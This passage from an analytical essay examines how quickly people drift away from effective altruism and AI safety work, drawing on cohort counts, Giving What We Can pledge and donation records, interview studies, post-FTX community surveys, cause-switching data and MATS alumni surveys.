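| Early staff of another organisation | Dropping out | about 6 | 14% | 2.5% |
| 69 people at the 2014 retreat | Doing less than keeping a pledge | 6 | 14% | 2.6% |
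| 24 speakers among them | Same | 6 | 4% | 0.7% |
| 14 staff among them | Same | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| 45 people who were not speakers | Same | 6 | 20% | 3.7% |
| About 27 major career changes | Dropping out | about 2 | 0% | 0% |
| EA Survey, comparing totals | Missing from the later total | 4–5 | 40% | 10–12% |
| EA Survey, 2015 to 2017 | No matching email address | 2 | 84% | 60% |
| EA Survey, 2015 to 2018 | No matching email address | 3 | 85% | 47% |
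| EA Survey, 2017 to 2018 | No matching email address | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| Users of the Centre's services in 2020 | No trace in its records | under 1 | 30–44% | not converted |
| 129 staff of related organisations | No trace, then looked up by hand | about 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The email figures belong in the table only as a warning. Setting them aside, losses among staff and other well-connected people mostly fall between zero and 5% a year, and losses in the wider movement may be nearer 10%. Dickens's 10% is thus a reasonable guess for a broad membership and probably too pessimistic for the kind of person who takes a job in the field. (Giving What We Can's own rough figure of 5% a year, the sixth of Todd's sources, lies in between.)

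Matt Lerner, a commenter on Todd's review, pooled the results for which he had sample sizes and estimated an average dropout rate of about 23% over five years (90% interval 5% to 41%), or 5% a year. Todd objected that it made little sense to combine groups with such different levels of engagement. Lerner replied that his method, a random-effects meta-analysis, assumes that each group has a different underlying rate. The rate for any particular group may therefore differ from the 23% average.

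When Lerner added engagement to his model, highly engaged members had a five-year dropout rate about 21 percentage points lower. In another version of the model, the gap was 31 points, with rates of 38% for the less engaged and 7% for the highly engaged. He warned that the data set might be too small for this analysis. Still, the retreat sample shows the same pattern, and someone planning to train new safety researchers would do better to consider which of the two groups the recruits resemble than to apply a 23% rate to all of them.

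### Friends as judges, and a young movement

Some of the groups are so small that one or two departures greatly change the result. If two more of the 24 speakers had left, the group's yearly loss would have been 2.2% instead of 0.7%. A single departure among 24 people is statistically compatible with a true six-year loss as high as 21%.

In most of these studies, the judges were friends or colleagues of the people they were judging. This makes it easier to find out what someone is doing now, and Todd's team could settle many cases from memory. But it can also lead to errors in both directions. Judges may undercount drift by being generous to a friend who has drifted a little, or by leaving out people they no longer hear from. They may also overcount it by assuming too soon that someone has lost interest. In the comments on Savoie's post, one mother described how other effective altruists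 kept assuming after she had a baby that she no longer cared about having a high impact, while nobody assumed this about the child's father. She worried that such beliefs could become self-fulfilling, because people often pass on opportunities by word of mouth to those they think will be interested.

Savoie's groups are also weakened by his sorting people by dedication after he knew who had left. He may have remembered those who left as less committed than they had been, which would make the 50% group look more loyal than it was and the 10% group less loyal. 80,000 Hours had a similar problem, because it could rate a career change as one of its best at any time after the change, and people who had already given up by then were unlikely to be chosen.

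The movement was also very young. The median age in the 2020 survey was 27, and nine in ten respondents were about 41 or younger. Todd saw the effect of children, mortgages and middle age as a big uncertainty. He had not seen many people leave because of them, but most members were still under 35, so there was little evidence. He noted that people in other causes seem to become less active as they age, although they may still support those causes.

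There had also been no major scandal, as Todd noted in 2020, and he acknowledged that the record might understate losses for that reason. He assumed in all his estimates that effective altruism would continue in something like its existing form, and left readers to add their own estimate of the chance that it would collapse. All the counts above end by 2021, before the fall of FTX, so they measure independent losses in quiet years and provide almost no evidence about the correlated losses that could damage a movement most.

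### Whether people who stay keep staying

Todd's overall estimates of people's chances of becoming less involved within five years depended heavily on how well connected they were. He put the chance at about 10% for a core of some 500 highly engaged, enthusiastic people with friends or colleagues in the movement, perhaps 20% for the 2,000 or so most engaged people, 30% for enthusiasts without many social ties, and 40% for Giving What We Can members who were not otherwise involved. Those are yearly rates of about 2%, 4%, 7% and 10%. He thought ties to other members mattered more than professed dedication, and expected someone who worked for an effective altruist organisation to be more likely to stay involved than someone who planned to give away half their income but had no good friends in the community.

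He also guessed that the hazard rate falls over time. Losses in years five to ten might be 50–75% of those in the first five, and later losses lower still, so perhaps half of all the people who ever leave do so in the first ten years. The evidence for this is thin. Departures from the 2011 team seemed to come mostly in the early years, and Savoie thought his own contacts had drifted slightly more at the beginning. There were no data beyond ten years.

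For the core group, Todd supposed that 10% would leave in the first five years, 7% in the next five and 15% between years ten and thirty. About 68% of them would then stay for good. He first took this to mean about 20 years of involvement on average. A commenter called Larks redid the sum for a forty-year career and got just over 30. People who leave in the first period stay for two and a half years on average, those in the second for seven and a half and those in the third for twenty, and everyone else stays for forty:

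0.10 × 2.5 + 0.07 × 7.5 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.68 × 40 ≈ 31 years.

Todd had assumed that a typical member would leave before the middle of a career. He accepted the correction and concluded that much of what the most engaged people would achieve lay 15 or more years in the future. If he is right, this supports the compounding argument, because a recruit's best years may still be available if AI arrives late.

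The falling hazard rate explains only a small part of how long core members are expected to stay involved. If the core group kept losing 10% of its remaining members every five years, they would stay involved for about 27 years on average. With a constant loss of 20% every five years, the average is about 19 years, and with 40% it is under 10. The estimate therefore depends more on the first few years of data than on the guess about what happens afterwards, at least for people who start out in the core.

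If the ten trainees behave like Todd's core group, about eight will still be involved after fifteen years. If they behave like his loosely attached pledgers, and 40% of those remaining leave every five years, only about two will still be involved. If that loss halves in each later period, to 20% and then 10%, about four will remain. New graduates of a safety course are unlikely to resemble the core group when they finish, though some may join it if they find jobs and friends in the field.

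### Since 2021

In January 2022 Todd wrote under his own review that these were still the best data on dropout he knew of. Nobody seems to have repeated any of the cohort studies since, or checked what became of the 2014 retreat guests or Savoie's acquaintances after the FTX collapse. Later EA Surveys have asked members how likely they are to stay, but people who have already left don't answer, and Savoie's acquaintances who drifted away had also been confident that they would stay.

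The Centre for Effective Altruism reports how many people take part in its programmes. Engagement fell moderately during 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in the first year of the Centre's strategy for 2025 and 2026, against a target of 7.5–10%. Any plan that relies on this year's recruits still being involved in fifteen years depends heavily on how many people stay, which these totals don't show. A 20% rise could mean that 5% of participants left and 25% arrived, or that 40% left and 60% arrived.

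Totals may become even harder to interpret for AI safety. One commenter on Todd's review suggested that as causes like AI safety become more mainstream, people working on them will need effective altruism less, because they will find plenty of colleagues and employers elsewhere. They would disappear from the movement's records while still doing the work it had hoped they would do. Lerner made a related point, that effective altruists should want their values to spread beyond the community, and that changing values among those who stay may be the more serious problem.

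In a proper study, as Todd described it, researchers would choose a group in advance, record whatever might predict who leaves, and make a great effort to find every member five years later. The group need not be large. According to a calculation in the Centre's 2021 statistics, detecting a fall in yearly retention from 95% to 90% would take a sample of 185 people. That was more than the Centre had evaluated, so it was considering other measures, and its first choice was to focus on people who use its services. But the figure of 185 is for a single year. After five years, the same two rates would leave 77% and 59% of the group, and by the same calculation about 47 people would be enough to detect the difference.

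## What pledge and donation records show

Giving What We Can's donation records come close to the kind of study Todd wanted. Its main pledge is a lifelong commitment to give at least 10% of one's income to highly effective charities. Members can donate through its website, which logs the gift, or report gifts made elsewhere. The organisation can then count how many of each year's new pledgers recorded a donation five or ten years later, without relying on friends' memories.

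Giving What We Can encourages members to report their gifts but doesn't require it, so a member who stops reporting may or may not have stopped giving. Pledgers are also a different group from people who work on AI safety, and the charities it recommends work on global health and animal welfare as well as catastrophic risks.

### A changing estimate

In 2014 the organisation counted 1.7% of its members leaving each year and another 4.7% going silent. The total of 6.4% is not far from the rough 5% that Todd used. If a cohort lost 6.4% of its members each year, about 72% would remain after five years.

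Michael Townsend and Sjir Hoeijmakers, who evaluated the organisation's work in 2020–2022, were even more optimistic about donations. They found that the average recorded donation per member stayed level or rose slightly as pledges aged, counting members who reported nothing as zero. They had expected it to decline. Some members dropped out, but the others gave enough extra to make up for it.

Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, came to a different conclusion by separating two things that this average had combined: the share of members who record any donation in a given year, and the amount those members give. In recent cohorts the amount was fairly stable, at about $8,500 a year (in 2024 dollars, as are all the sums below). The share recording a donation fell from 59% in the first year to about 30% five years after pledging. Whitfield fitted this formula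 to the cohorts of 2013 to 2023, where t is the number of years since the pledge:

P(t) = 27.8% + (59.4% − 27.8%) × 0.52^t

In the formula, the share never falls below 27.8%, and the gap above that floor shrinks by 48% a year. The share is 44% after one year, 36% after two and 29% after five. Whitfield assumed that people pledge at about 30 and give until they retire at 65. The average member records donations in 10.4 of those 35 years, worth about $88,000. The previous evaluation's figure was about $136,000.

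### Two cohorts year by year

The organisation has also published the figures behind the formula. The table covers 94 people who pledged in 2011 and 605 who pledged in 2018. Year 0 is the first twelve months after each person's pledge, and the average gift again counts members who reported nothing as giving zero.

| Year | 2011: members recording | Share | Average gift | 2018: members recording | Share | Average gift |
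|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 63% | $4,500 | 352 | 58% | $2,690 |
| 1 | 60 | 64% | $7,540 | 248 | 41% | $2,720 |
| 2 | 50 | 53% | $9,850 | 205 | 34% | $3,700 |
| 3 | 51 | 54% | $6,780 | 186 | 31% | $5,060 |
| 4 | 47 | 50% | $6,380 | 160 | 26% | $2,390 |
| 5 | 31 | 33% | $15,390 | 142 | 23% | $1,990 |
| 6 | 30 | 32% | $5,470 | | | |
| 7 | 28 | 30% | $4,430 | | | |
| 8 | 27 | 29% | $7,070 | | | |
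| 9 | 25 | 27% | $5,400 | | | |
| 10 | 27 | 29% | $13,430 | | | |
| 11 | 26 | 28% | $7,170 | | | |
| 12 | 28 | 30% | $12,770 | | | |

About four in ten members of each cohort recorded nothing even in year 0, so neither curve starts at 100%. Some may have had no income yet, since half of the 2018 pledgers who stated their age were about 25 or younger. Others may have given without reporting it, or never acted on the pledge. Members leaving can't explain the rise in the 2010 cohort, where the share recording a donation went from 22% in year 0 to 61% in year 1.

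The yearly rate of loss depends heavily on the starting group. If 30% of all pledgers remain after five years, the average loss is 21% a year. If we count only the 59% who recorded something in year 0 as the starting group, about half remain, and the loss is about 13% a year. The lower rate is a better guide to how quickly people stop once they have started, although some people who recorded something in year 5 had recorded nothing in year 0.

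Jeff Kaufman, a member of the effective altruism community, looked at the organisation's reporting data and saw a steep early loss followed by a loss of about 2–6% a year, with later cohorts falling faster. The published tables largely support him. After year 3, the number of members recording a donation fell by an average of 4.2% a year for the 2013 cohort, 3.5% for 2014, 4.4% for 2015, 5.2% for 2016 and 6.4% for 2017. It fell by 12.6% a year for the 2018 cohort, though that figure covers only two years.

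The sudden drop in the 2011 cohort between years 4 and 5 needs a separate explanation. The number of members recording donations also fell sharply in the 2009, 2010 and 2012 cohorts in the pledge year that began in 2016. Across all four cohorts it fell from 138 to 100, a loss of 28%, compared with 5% the year before and 7% the year after. People who joined in four different years are unlikely to have lost interest at the same time for unrelated reasons, so a common cause may have affected them all, or the organisation may have changed how it logged donations. Whitfield mentions doubts about whether a later data transfer, in 2018, handled recurring donations correctly, so a fault in the records would not be surprising.

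The floor of 27.8% also looks too high. Five of the six oldest cohorts in Whitfield's model had fallen below it by their latest year, and the 2018 cohort was at 23.5% after only five years. The floor matters because almost two-thirds of the $88,000 comes from years 11 to 34, which none of these cohorts had reached. If the number of donors kept falling by 4% a year after year 10, the total would be about $67,000. Whitfield accepted that the share might fall further, but assumed that larger gifts from the remaining donors would roughly offset this.

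### Not recording and not giving

Members can keep a pledge without reporting their donations. To find out how many do, Whitfield's team surveyed a sample of pledgers about their donations in 2023. Only about 10% of those who had recorded nothing that year replied, compared with 37% of the rest. Of the 48 members with no recorded donations who answered the question, 20 said they had given nothing to highly effective charities and 28 said they had given something. The average across the group was about $4,500.

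If those 48 were typical of the roughly 5,300 silent members, the organisation's records for 2023 were missing almost $25 million in donations, nearly as much as the $28.5 million they included. The recorded figure leaves out a few of the very largest donors. Whitfield found this implausible and suspected that people who had kept their pledge were more willing to reply.

The team then emailed 50 people who had recorded nothing and ignored the first survey, and also messaged 25 of them on LinkedIn. Six gave a figure for their donations to highly effective charities, and all six said zero. The difference between 20 out of 48 and 6 out of 6 is statistically significant (p < 0.01), which supports Whitfield's suspicion.

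However, two more people said they had donated but gave no amount, and one of them wasn't sure how much had gone to highly effective charities. The team excluded both. If both count as donors, the result is 6 out of 8, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.13. The follow-up makes it less likely that most silent members are giving, but it is too small to show how many are.

Whitfield also calculated a lower estimate by assuming that nobody who ignored the first survey had given anything. About 65% of those who pledged before 2023 recorded nothing that year, and on this assumption only about 5% of that group gave. Together with the 35% who did record a donation, just under 40% of members would have been giving to highly effective charities. (The evaluation then says that 40% may *not* be giving, which appears to be a slip, since the calculation implies about 60%.) If the 48 who replied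 had been typical, the share giving would have been about 73%. The true figure is probably nearer the lower estimate, because people who break a promise are less likely to answer questions about it.

Even a reliable figure for one year would not show how many members had permanently stopped giving. Most people in the follow-up said they intended to donate in future or had lacked the income in 2023. A member who gave 10% of her income to a local hospital would count as giving nothing, because the question was about highly effective charities.

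The records can also overstate donations. Members could report a recurring donation, and the system kept adding it to their record until they cancelled it, even if they had stopped paying. These recurring reports made up about 20% of the pledge donations on record for 2023–2024. The organisation now requires members to confirm them every year, but it has not corrected the older data. Whitfield thought that doing so could reduce recorded lifetime donations by 20% or more, which would lower the floor further.

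The cohort tables also exclude people who formally resigned their pledge, but this makes little difference because the tables still include 8,687 (97.6%) of the 8,901 pledges that began between 2009 and 2023. Hardly anyone who loses interest formally resigns, so a movement that counts only resignations will greatly underestimate its losses.

### Fewer donors, similar sums

The number of donors in a cohort can fall by almost half without reducing the total it gives. In the 2017 cohort, 418 members recorded a donation in year 0 and 231 did in year 6. The average donation per cohort member barely changed, from $2,590 to $2,660, because the average among those who recorded a donation rose from $5,580 to $10,350.

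The average donation can rise without anyone giving more. If one member gives $2,000 and another $10,000, the average rises from $6,000 to $10,000 when the first one leaves, although the total falls. In the 2017 cohort the total held steady, so larger gifts must have made up for the donors who disappeared.

Giving What We Can found that 18 major donors gave 21.7% of the money pledgers recorded for 2023, even after it excluded people who average more than $1 million a year. The 18 gave about $343,000 each, compared with $7,900 each for the other 2,826 donors. When one major donor joins or increases a gift, the added money can hide the loss of about 43 ordinary donors, and losing one major donor can lower the total by as much as losing those 43.

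Such donors make the averages erratic. In the 2012 cohort, 42, 41 and 39 members recorded donations in years 8, 9 and 10, while the average gift went from $23,810 to $77,530 to $17,630.

This helps explain why evaluators have disagreed about whether giving declines. *GWWC's giving multiplier*, another analysis of the organisation's data, found that each year's pledgers gave about the same amount year after year, with rising incomes roughly offsetting attrition. That fits the 2016 and 2017 cohorts, but not the 2020 cohort, whose average gift fell from $5,640 to $3,260 in three years, or the 2021 cohort, whose average gift halved in two years. These newer members may yet give more as their careers advance, but a 2022 forecast that assumed they would give like the older cohorts would have been too high so far.

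Across the whole membership, the number of pledges in the tables grew by 7% between the pledge years that began in 2022 and 2023, from 8,116 to 8,687. The number of members recording a donation fell by 5%, from 3,235 to 3,072, because the existing cohorts lost 522 donors and the new one added 359. The total amount recorded fell by about 2%, from $30.5 million to $30.0 million. Late reporting may explain part of both declines.

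Total donations are the right measure for a charity that needs to pay salaries next year, but a steady total can exaggerate what the movement has achieved, because large donors are more likely to say they would have given anyway. In one of Whitfield's surveys, the group of largest donors, who averaged $120,000 in 2023, attributed 41% of their giving to Giving What We Can, while the group of smallest donors, who averaged $3,200, attributed 68%. The only two respondents who averaged more than $1 million a year said Giving What We Can had not changed how much they gave.

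For an investment in people, the number of members matters more, because a research field can't make up for losing 43 researchers by recruiting one, the way a charity can make up for losing 43 donors by finding one rich donor.

### Before and after the FTX collapse

The pledge records, unlike the earlier counts, continue past the collapse of FTX, so they offer some evidence on whether a scandal makes members leave all at once.

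Pledge and donation records show no sudden exodus. In the 2013 to 2017 cohorts, 902 members recorded donations in the pledge year that began in 2021, 851 in the next (down 5.7%) and 804 in the one after that (down 5.5%). Newer members were only slightly more likely to drop out than earlier ones. The 2022 cohort lost 31% of its donors between years 0 and 1, compared with 27% to 30% for the previous four cohorts. Some departures could be missing from these figures because nobody cancelled the members' recurring donation reports, but there would have to be a great many such cases to conceal a collapse.

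Recruitment changed much more. The number of new pledges fell by 62%, from 1,520 in 2022 to 584 in 2023. Whitfield attributes the slowdown of 2023–2024 partly to slower growth in the wider effective altruism movement and partly to the organisation not concentrating on recruiting pledgers until early 2024. The scandal therefore doesn't explain the whole drop, but the contrast suggests that a shock may shrink a movement more by deterring new members than by driving out existing ones. Tracking only existing members would miss that loss. Recruitment has since partly recovered, with 790 new pledges in 2024 and further growth of 24% in 2025.

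### Faster losses and trial pledges

That growth figure comes from Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, published in June 2026, which also revised the retention estimates again. Members dropped out faster than Whitfield had estimated, as one would expect if the floor was too high, and those who stayed gave more over time. The organisation still expects the average new pledger to donate about $100,000 in total. It previously reached that figure by adding an allowance for unrecorded gifts to Whitfield's $88,000.

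If a smaller share of members donate but the total stays the same, each remaining donor has to give more. With a floor of 20% instead of 27.8%, the average member would record donations in 7.8 years instead of 10.4, and each active donor would have to give about $11,300 a year instead of $8,500 to keep the total the same. The forecast for total donations may be no worse than before, but it depends on fewer people.

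The evaluation also found much better retention among people who had taken a trial pledge, a commitment to give for a limited period, before making the lifelong one. Partly for this reason, Giving What We Can more than doubled its estimate of the value of a trial pledge, to $5,000. Only about 10% of the 4,892 trial pledges that began between 2014 and 2023 and had ended by 2025 led to a lifelong pledge.

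As with mentoring, better retention after a trial doesn't show that the trial made anyone more committed. The trial may only have deterred people who would have given up anyway, in which case asking everyone to start with one would improve the retention figures without producing more long-term donors. The same doubt applies to an AI safety fellowship whose graduates stay in the field longer than people who enter it directly.

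## Why people leave or change priorities

Pledge records can show when a member stopped reporting donations, but not why. Finding out why requires asking people, and those who answer are mostly the ones who stayed.

### Eighteen interviews

Marisa Jurczyk found sixteen of her eighteen interviewees through effective altruism groups on Facebook and the other two through referrals. Her requirements for taking part were similar to Savoie's. She talked to each person for half an hour to an hour, looked for recurring themes and counted how many people raised each one.

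Jurczyk distinguishes several kinds of drift. In hierarchical drift, a person keeps the same values but ranks them differently, like a new father who still worries about AI but now puts his children first. In transformative drift, a person gains or loses a value. She also separates abstract values, such as reducing suffering, from concrete ones, such as animal welfare or preventing human extinction.

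Fifteen of the eighteen thought that they or others might leave after losing touch with the community by moving away, losing a job at one of its organisations or falling out with other members. Twelve mentioned competing values, such as personal comfort, other political causes and, most often, family. Ten said that reading, going to events or volunteering seemed to keep them committed.

These counts mix experience with guesswork, because Jurczyk asked people why they had drifted, why they might drift in future, and why others had or might. Of the three who had moved away from the movement's values, one blamed conflict with other members, another burnout, and the third both burnout and leaving a city with an active group. Yet none of the eighteen named burnout as something that might make them leave in future. People may be better at predicting that they will have children than that they will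 burn out, though three cases are too few to establish that.

The sample also contained nobody who had left. Jurczyk asked her interviewees to refer people who had, but only two of those referred agreed to talk, and both were still heavily involved. About 61% of her sample had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, compared with 36% of people in the movement's 2018 survey. Without leavers for comparison, she couldn't tell whether a trait common among her interviewees helped them stay. Half of them had changed cause, for example, but she saw no substantial difference in openness to new ideas between those who had drifted and those who hadn't. All three who had drifted were earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate), but she suspected that people in such jobs might have less contact with other members.

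### Jobs, moves and children

Savoie talked to people who had drifted and found no single consistent reason. In *Empirical data on value drift*, he writes that a large factor for many of them was a life change, such as starting work after university, moving to another city, changing employer, marrying or having children.

One reader argued that such changes usually affect people's behaviour before their values, because people partly infer their values from what they do. Savoie thought values could also change first, and used "value drift" for both. He would not apply the term to someone slowed by an injury, or to a couple who had always planned to have children and then arranged their lives around them. A field that invested in these people still loses some of their working hours. But if the reader is right, there is a period when someone has stopped taking part but still cares, and could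 easily come back. The interviewee who had moved away from an active group started taking part again after returning to the city.

Another set of interviews gives more weight to problems within the movement. For *Retention in EA* (2021), Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism interviewed about twenty people whom colleagues had recommended as knowledgeable about the subject. He asked about members who had been highly engaged, a group he estimated at 1,500 to 2,500 people worldwide. Eleven interviewees said, unprompted, that people leave because they can't find a way to contribute. Nine mentioned conflict, disagreement about causes or a poor cultural fit, though West later told a reader that only one of the nine had mentioned disagreement about causes. Seven mentioned a major life event, and five mentioned burnout or poor mental health.

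By this account, few highly engaged people leave because they change their minds about the movement's ideas. But West heard mostly from organisers of local groups, who may not know about former members' private doubts. "Can't find a way to contribute" is also ambiguous because, as a reader pointed out, some of these people may have taken valuable jobs outside the movement's own organisations. West would not count them as having left if they chose the job for its impact. He did think that others had left because they were unsuited to a short list of recommended careers and assumed there was no place for them.

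The reasons given also depend on who is asked. In the movement's 2019 survey, about 27% of the 1,553 people who answered the question knew someone who had disengaged. The reasons they gave most often were a lack of interest in the ideas (31%), bad experiences with other members (30%) and a lack of concrete opportunities (28%). People whose own interest had fallen most often said they had become too busy (18%). The first group chose from a list and the second wrote in their own words, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, someone who says they became too busy could be described by others as having lost interest, since being busy is the more comfortable explanation.

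### The collapse of FTX

These reasons mostly affect people one at a time, but the failure of FTX in November 2022 affected the whole movement at once. It is the best-documented case of correlated loss because Rethink Priorities was already running a survey when the news broke. The FTX Foundation's money disappeared almost immediately, and organisations that had planned around its grants could do little to prevent the loss.

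Members reacted less uniformly. Moss and Sleegers asked 1,312 people additional questions in December 2022 for *FTX Community Response Survey Results*. On average, these people rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being before the collapse. Of the 951 who gave both ratings, 43% rated their satisfaction lower after the collapse and 4% rated it higher. Most of the drops were a single point.

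About 31% had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures, and 38% were less likely to associate with effective altruism. Majorities had new concerns about the organisations that run the community (58%) and about its norms (55%), but only 25% did about its principles. Many people therefore came to think worse of the institutions while keeping the values that had drawn them to the movement.

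A year later, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers surveyed 398 people for *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*. Average satisfaction, which was 7.26 in 2020 according to *EA Survey 2022*, had fallen further, from 6.99 to 6.77. Yet respondents thought it had risen since the collapse. Those the researchers could match across both surveys remembered their satisfaction after the collapse as 6.9, but they had reported 7.4 at the time. They may have misremembered, or they may have been thinking of a low point months later, after more details came out. The half-point fall in the first survey has the same problem because it also relied on memory, although ratings in the main 2022 survey did fall after the news broke.

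In the later survey, 39% said they had become less engaged over the past year and 29% more engaged. On a similar question in 2019 about interest in effective altruism, 43% reported an increase and 18% a decrease. The reversal is large, although the two questions differ and newcomers, whose interest is often still growing, may have made up more of the earlier sample.

Far fewer people reported stopping altogether:

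| Change reported in the later survey | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Stopped referring to "EA" but still promoted its ideas or projects | 31% |
| Temporarily stopped promoting effective altruism | 15% |
| Stopped using its online spaces | 7% |
| Permanently stopped promoting its ideas or projects | 6% |
| Stopped attending its events | 6% |
| Stopped working on any of its projects | 4% |
| Stopped donating | 3% |

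People who had left entirely were unlikely to answer, so the lower rows probably understate the losses. One reader of the Rethink Priorities results made the same point about satisfaction, and thought 6.77 was a poor score for a community that people had chosen to join. The people in the first row kept promoting the work and dropped only the effective altruist label, so a count of self-described effective altruists could miss many of them.

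The shock also seems to have been milder among the people closest to AI safety. In the first survey, respondents who gave higher priority to longtermist causes (those focused on humanity's long-term future, such as AI risk and pandemics) had fewer concerns and were less likely to distance themselves. In the 2022 survey, Sleegers and Moss found that such respondents were more likely to expect to stay. Of all respondents, 84% thought they would probably still be involved in three years. The difference could partly reflect self-interest or loyalty, since FTX's founders had favoured longtermist causes too, but it suggests that one shouldn't apply the movement's average reaction to AI safety.

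A year after FTX collapsed, dissatisfied people cited other problems more often than the collapse. Of the 304 who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 13% cited FTX as very important, while 22% cited how the community chooses its causes and 16% cited an excessive focus on AI, existential risk or the long-term future. Moss suggested the scandal had weakened people's faith in their leaders and made them more receptive to older criticisms. If so, asking people to name their reasons will understate the scandal's effect.

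FTX's collapse wiped out almost all of one large fund but did not cause a comparable loss of members. In the pledge records, existing donors likewise left at roughly their usual rate, though new pledges fell sharply.

### Changes of cause that brought people to AI

Those who complained about the focus on AI were reacting to a real change, which had benefited AI safety. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* asked members whether they now prioritised a different cause from the one they had favoured when they joined. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42% did. Among those who described their original cause, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change, the next most common. When they had to choose one broad cause, just over half of all switchers picked the long-term future.

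Grouping people by their current top cause shows a similar pattern. Of those who chose the long-term future, 55% had changed cause since joining, compared with 16% of those who chose global poverty. Some of the 55% may have moved between two long-term causes, such as nuclear war and AI, and not all of them would have put AI first. But AI was the most common current top priority among people who had started with global poverty. A dropout study that counted changes of cause as losses would have recorded many of these people as leaving global poverty, even though AI safety was gaining their support.

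The trend continued in *EA Survey 2024*, where Pedersen and Moss report that AI risk had caught up with global health and poverty as the highest-rated cause. Of about 1,850 respondents, roughly 35% called AI a top priority and 30% said the same of global health, though they could choose more than one cause. Rethink Priorities notes that only AI and animal welfare have risen steadily in the ratings since they first appeared in the survey.

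The average rating for AI can rise without anybody changing their mind if the people who care most about poverty leave because the movement has turned towards AI. Jurczyk noted this possibility, writing that members who keep their original priorities may be left behind. The 2019 question avoids part of the problem because it covers respondents' own histories, but it still misses anyone who switched away from AI and then left. It can therefore show that many people moved towards AI, but not how many the field lost.

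Supporting a cause also doesn't necessarily mean working on it. Someone who starts rating AI as a top priority may keep teaching chemistry and donating to malaria charities, so these figures are better evidence of how many people might join the field than of how many work in it.

Priorities may not keep moving in AI's favour. Support for animal welfare is rising too. Between 2022 and 2024, AI's rating rose even though agreement with longtermism fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. One reader suggested that many people now expect AI to be dangerous within ten years and don't need a theory about future generations to worry about it. If so, support for AI safety depends less on which philosophical views are popular, but is more likely to fall if those ten years pass without serious harm from AI.

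### Drift as learning

Most people in AI safety would say that someone who switches priorities from poverty to AI has encountered better arguments, not that their values have drifted. Jurczyk cites the psychologists Anne Colby and William Damon, who interviewed people of exceptional moral commitment and found that they kept the general aim of helping others but repeatedly revised their ideas about how to do it. On this view, some changes of priority are a sign of healthy commitment. The evidence is suggestive at best, because Colby and Damon chose people who had stayed committed. Others may have revised their ideas just as often and then given up.

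Good and bad reasons for leaving are hard to tell apart, because people who drift for bad reasons also believe they have learned something. Someone who takes a highly paid job in advertising can conclude that the risks from AI were exaggerated, and someone who joins a capabilities team can conclude that safety research has to happen at the frontier. Either may be right, but both have a motive to find the argument convincing.

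The same doubt applies to people who move towards AI safety. In the 2019 survey, highly engaged members were more likely to have changed cause. They had probably read more of the arguments, but they had also spent more time among people who would think well of them for caring about AI. Moss has said that much of the community used to be extremely deferential to its central organisations. Anyone who counts every move towards AI safety as learning and every move away as drift assumes that AI safety is the right priority, which is part of what people changing cause are trying to decide.

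Two facts would help to show whether someone left for the reasons they give or because of an incentive. One is whether the reasons came before the incentive. A researcher who publishes her doubts while still employed in safety is more credible than one who first voices them after accepting another offer. The other is whether people with nothing to gain find the same reasons persuasive. Neither is conclusive, since someone can encounter a good argument and be offered more pay at about the same time. Organisations could make both easier to check by asking staff to write down in advance what would change their minds.

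### What a movement can influence

West's interviewees gave 32 reasons for leaving in the four categories above. Seven were life events, and the other 25 were problems a movement could address: a lack of suitable roles, poor fit or conflict, and burnout. That proportion is probably too high, because organisers are likely to notice the problems they deal with. Savoie's acquaintances gave more weight to changes in their own lives.

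Among the reasons people leave AI safety that can be addressed, the lack of jobs may be the most important. A field that trains newcomers faster than it creates jobs will lose many of them, however committed they are, and encouragement won't keep them. In that case, slower recruitment could raise the share of people who stay without reducing the number who eventually find work.

Friendship also seems to help keep people involved. Twelve of West's interviewees named friends or community as a reason people stay, more than named any other reason. Jurczyk recommends supporting local groups, but warns that mixing only with other members could lead to groupthink. A reader added that people with friends outside the movement are better placed to spread its ideas. Drawing members closer together to reduce departures could therefore also reduce recruitment. None of these studies tested whether any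 such measure works.

Graduation, marriage and children come at fairly predictable ages, and a movement can influence what happens afterwards. West described the typical case as someone who steps back temporarily after a major event and never rejoins, so it may help to keep in touch with new parents and offer them part-time work rather than assume they have lost interest.

Savoie also recommended making it harder to leave, for example by taking a degree in development economics instead of general economics. This might stop people from leaving when their motivation fades, but it would also stop those who had found a better use for their time. Making it harder to leave is difficult in AI safety, because capabilities teams pay for the same technical skills that the field needs.

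Mentoring and part-time work would have done little to limit the damage from FTX's collapse in 2022. Protecting against that kind of loss requires having several independent funders and keeping the field's reputation separate from any one movement. An AI safety community with its own name, money and training programmes would have been less exposed, but it might also have attracted fewer of the people who joined effective altruism to fight poverty and later became concerned about AI.

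## Where people trained in AI safety go

Alumni records from AI safety training programmes are the only direct evidence on people who set out to work in the field, as opposed to effective altruists in general. The programmes themselves produce most of the figures and also use them to attract applicants and donors.

### MATS

MATS is probably the largest fellowship in technical AI safety. It pairs about 120 fellows at a time with experienced researchers for 12 weeks. According to MATS, about three-quarters of the fellows continue for another 6–12 months with full funding.

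In 2024 MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of about 157 (46%) replied. Of those, 78% said they did alignment work (research on getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), 49% in a job or internship and 29% independently. One person (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities.

But more than half of the alumni didn't reply. The 78% is 56 people. If none of the other 85 alumni works in the field, retention is 36%, and if all of them do, it is 90%. Neither extreme is likely. People who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys, but many busy researchers ignore surveys too. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to do alignment work, 57% of all alumni would be doing it.

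Missing replies matter even more for capabilities work, because only one respondent reported doing any. If one in ten of the non-respondents had moved into it, the total would rise from one person to nine or ten, about 6% of all alumni. People who have made that move may well prefer not to tell a safety organisation.

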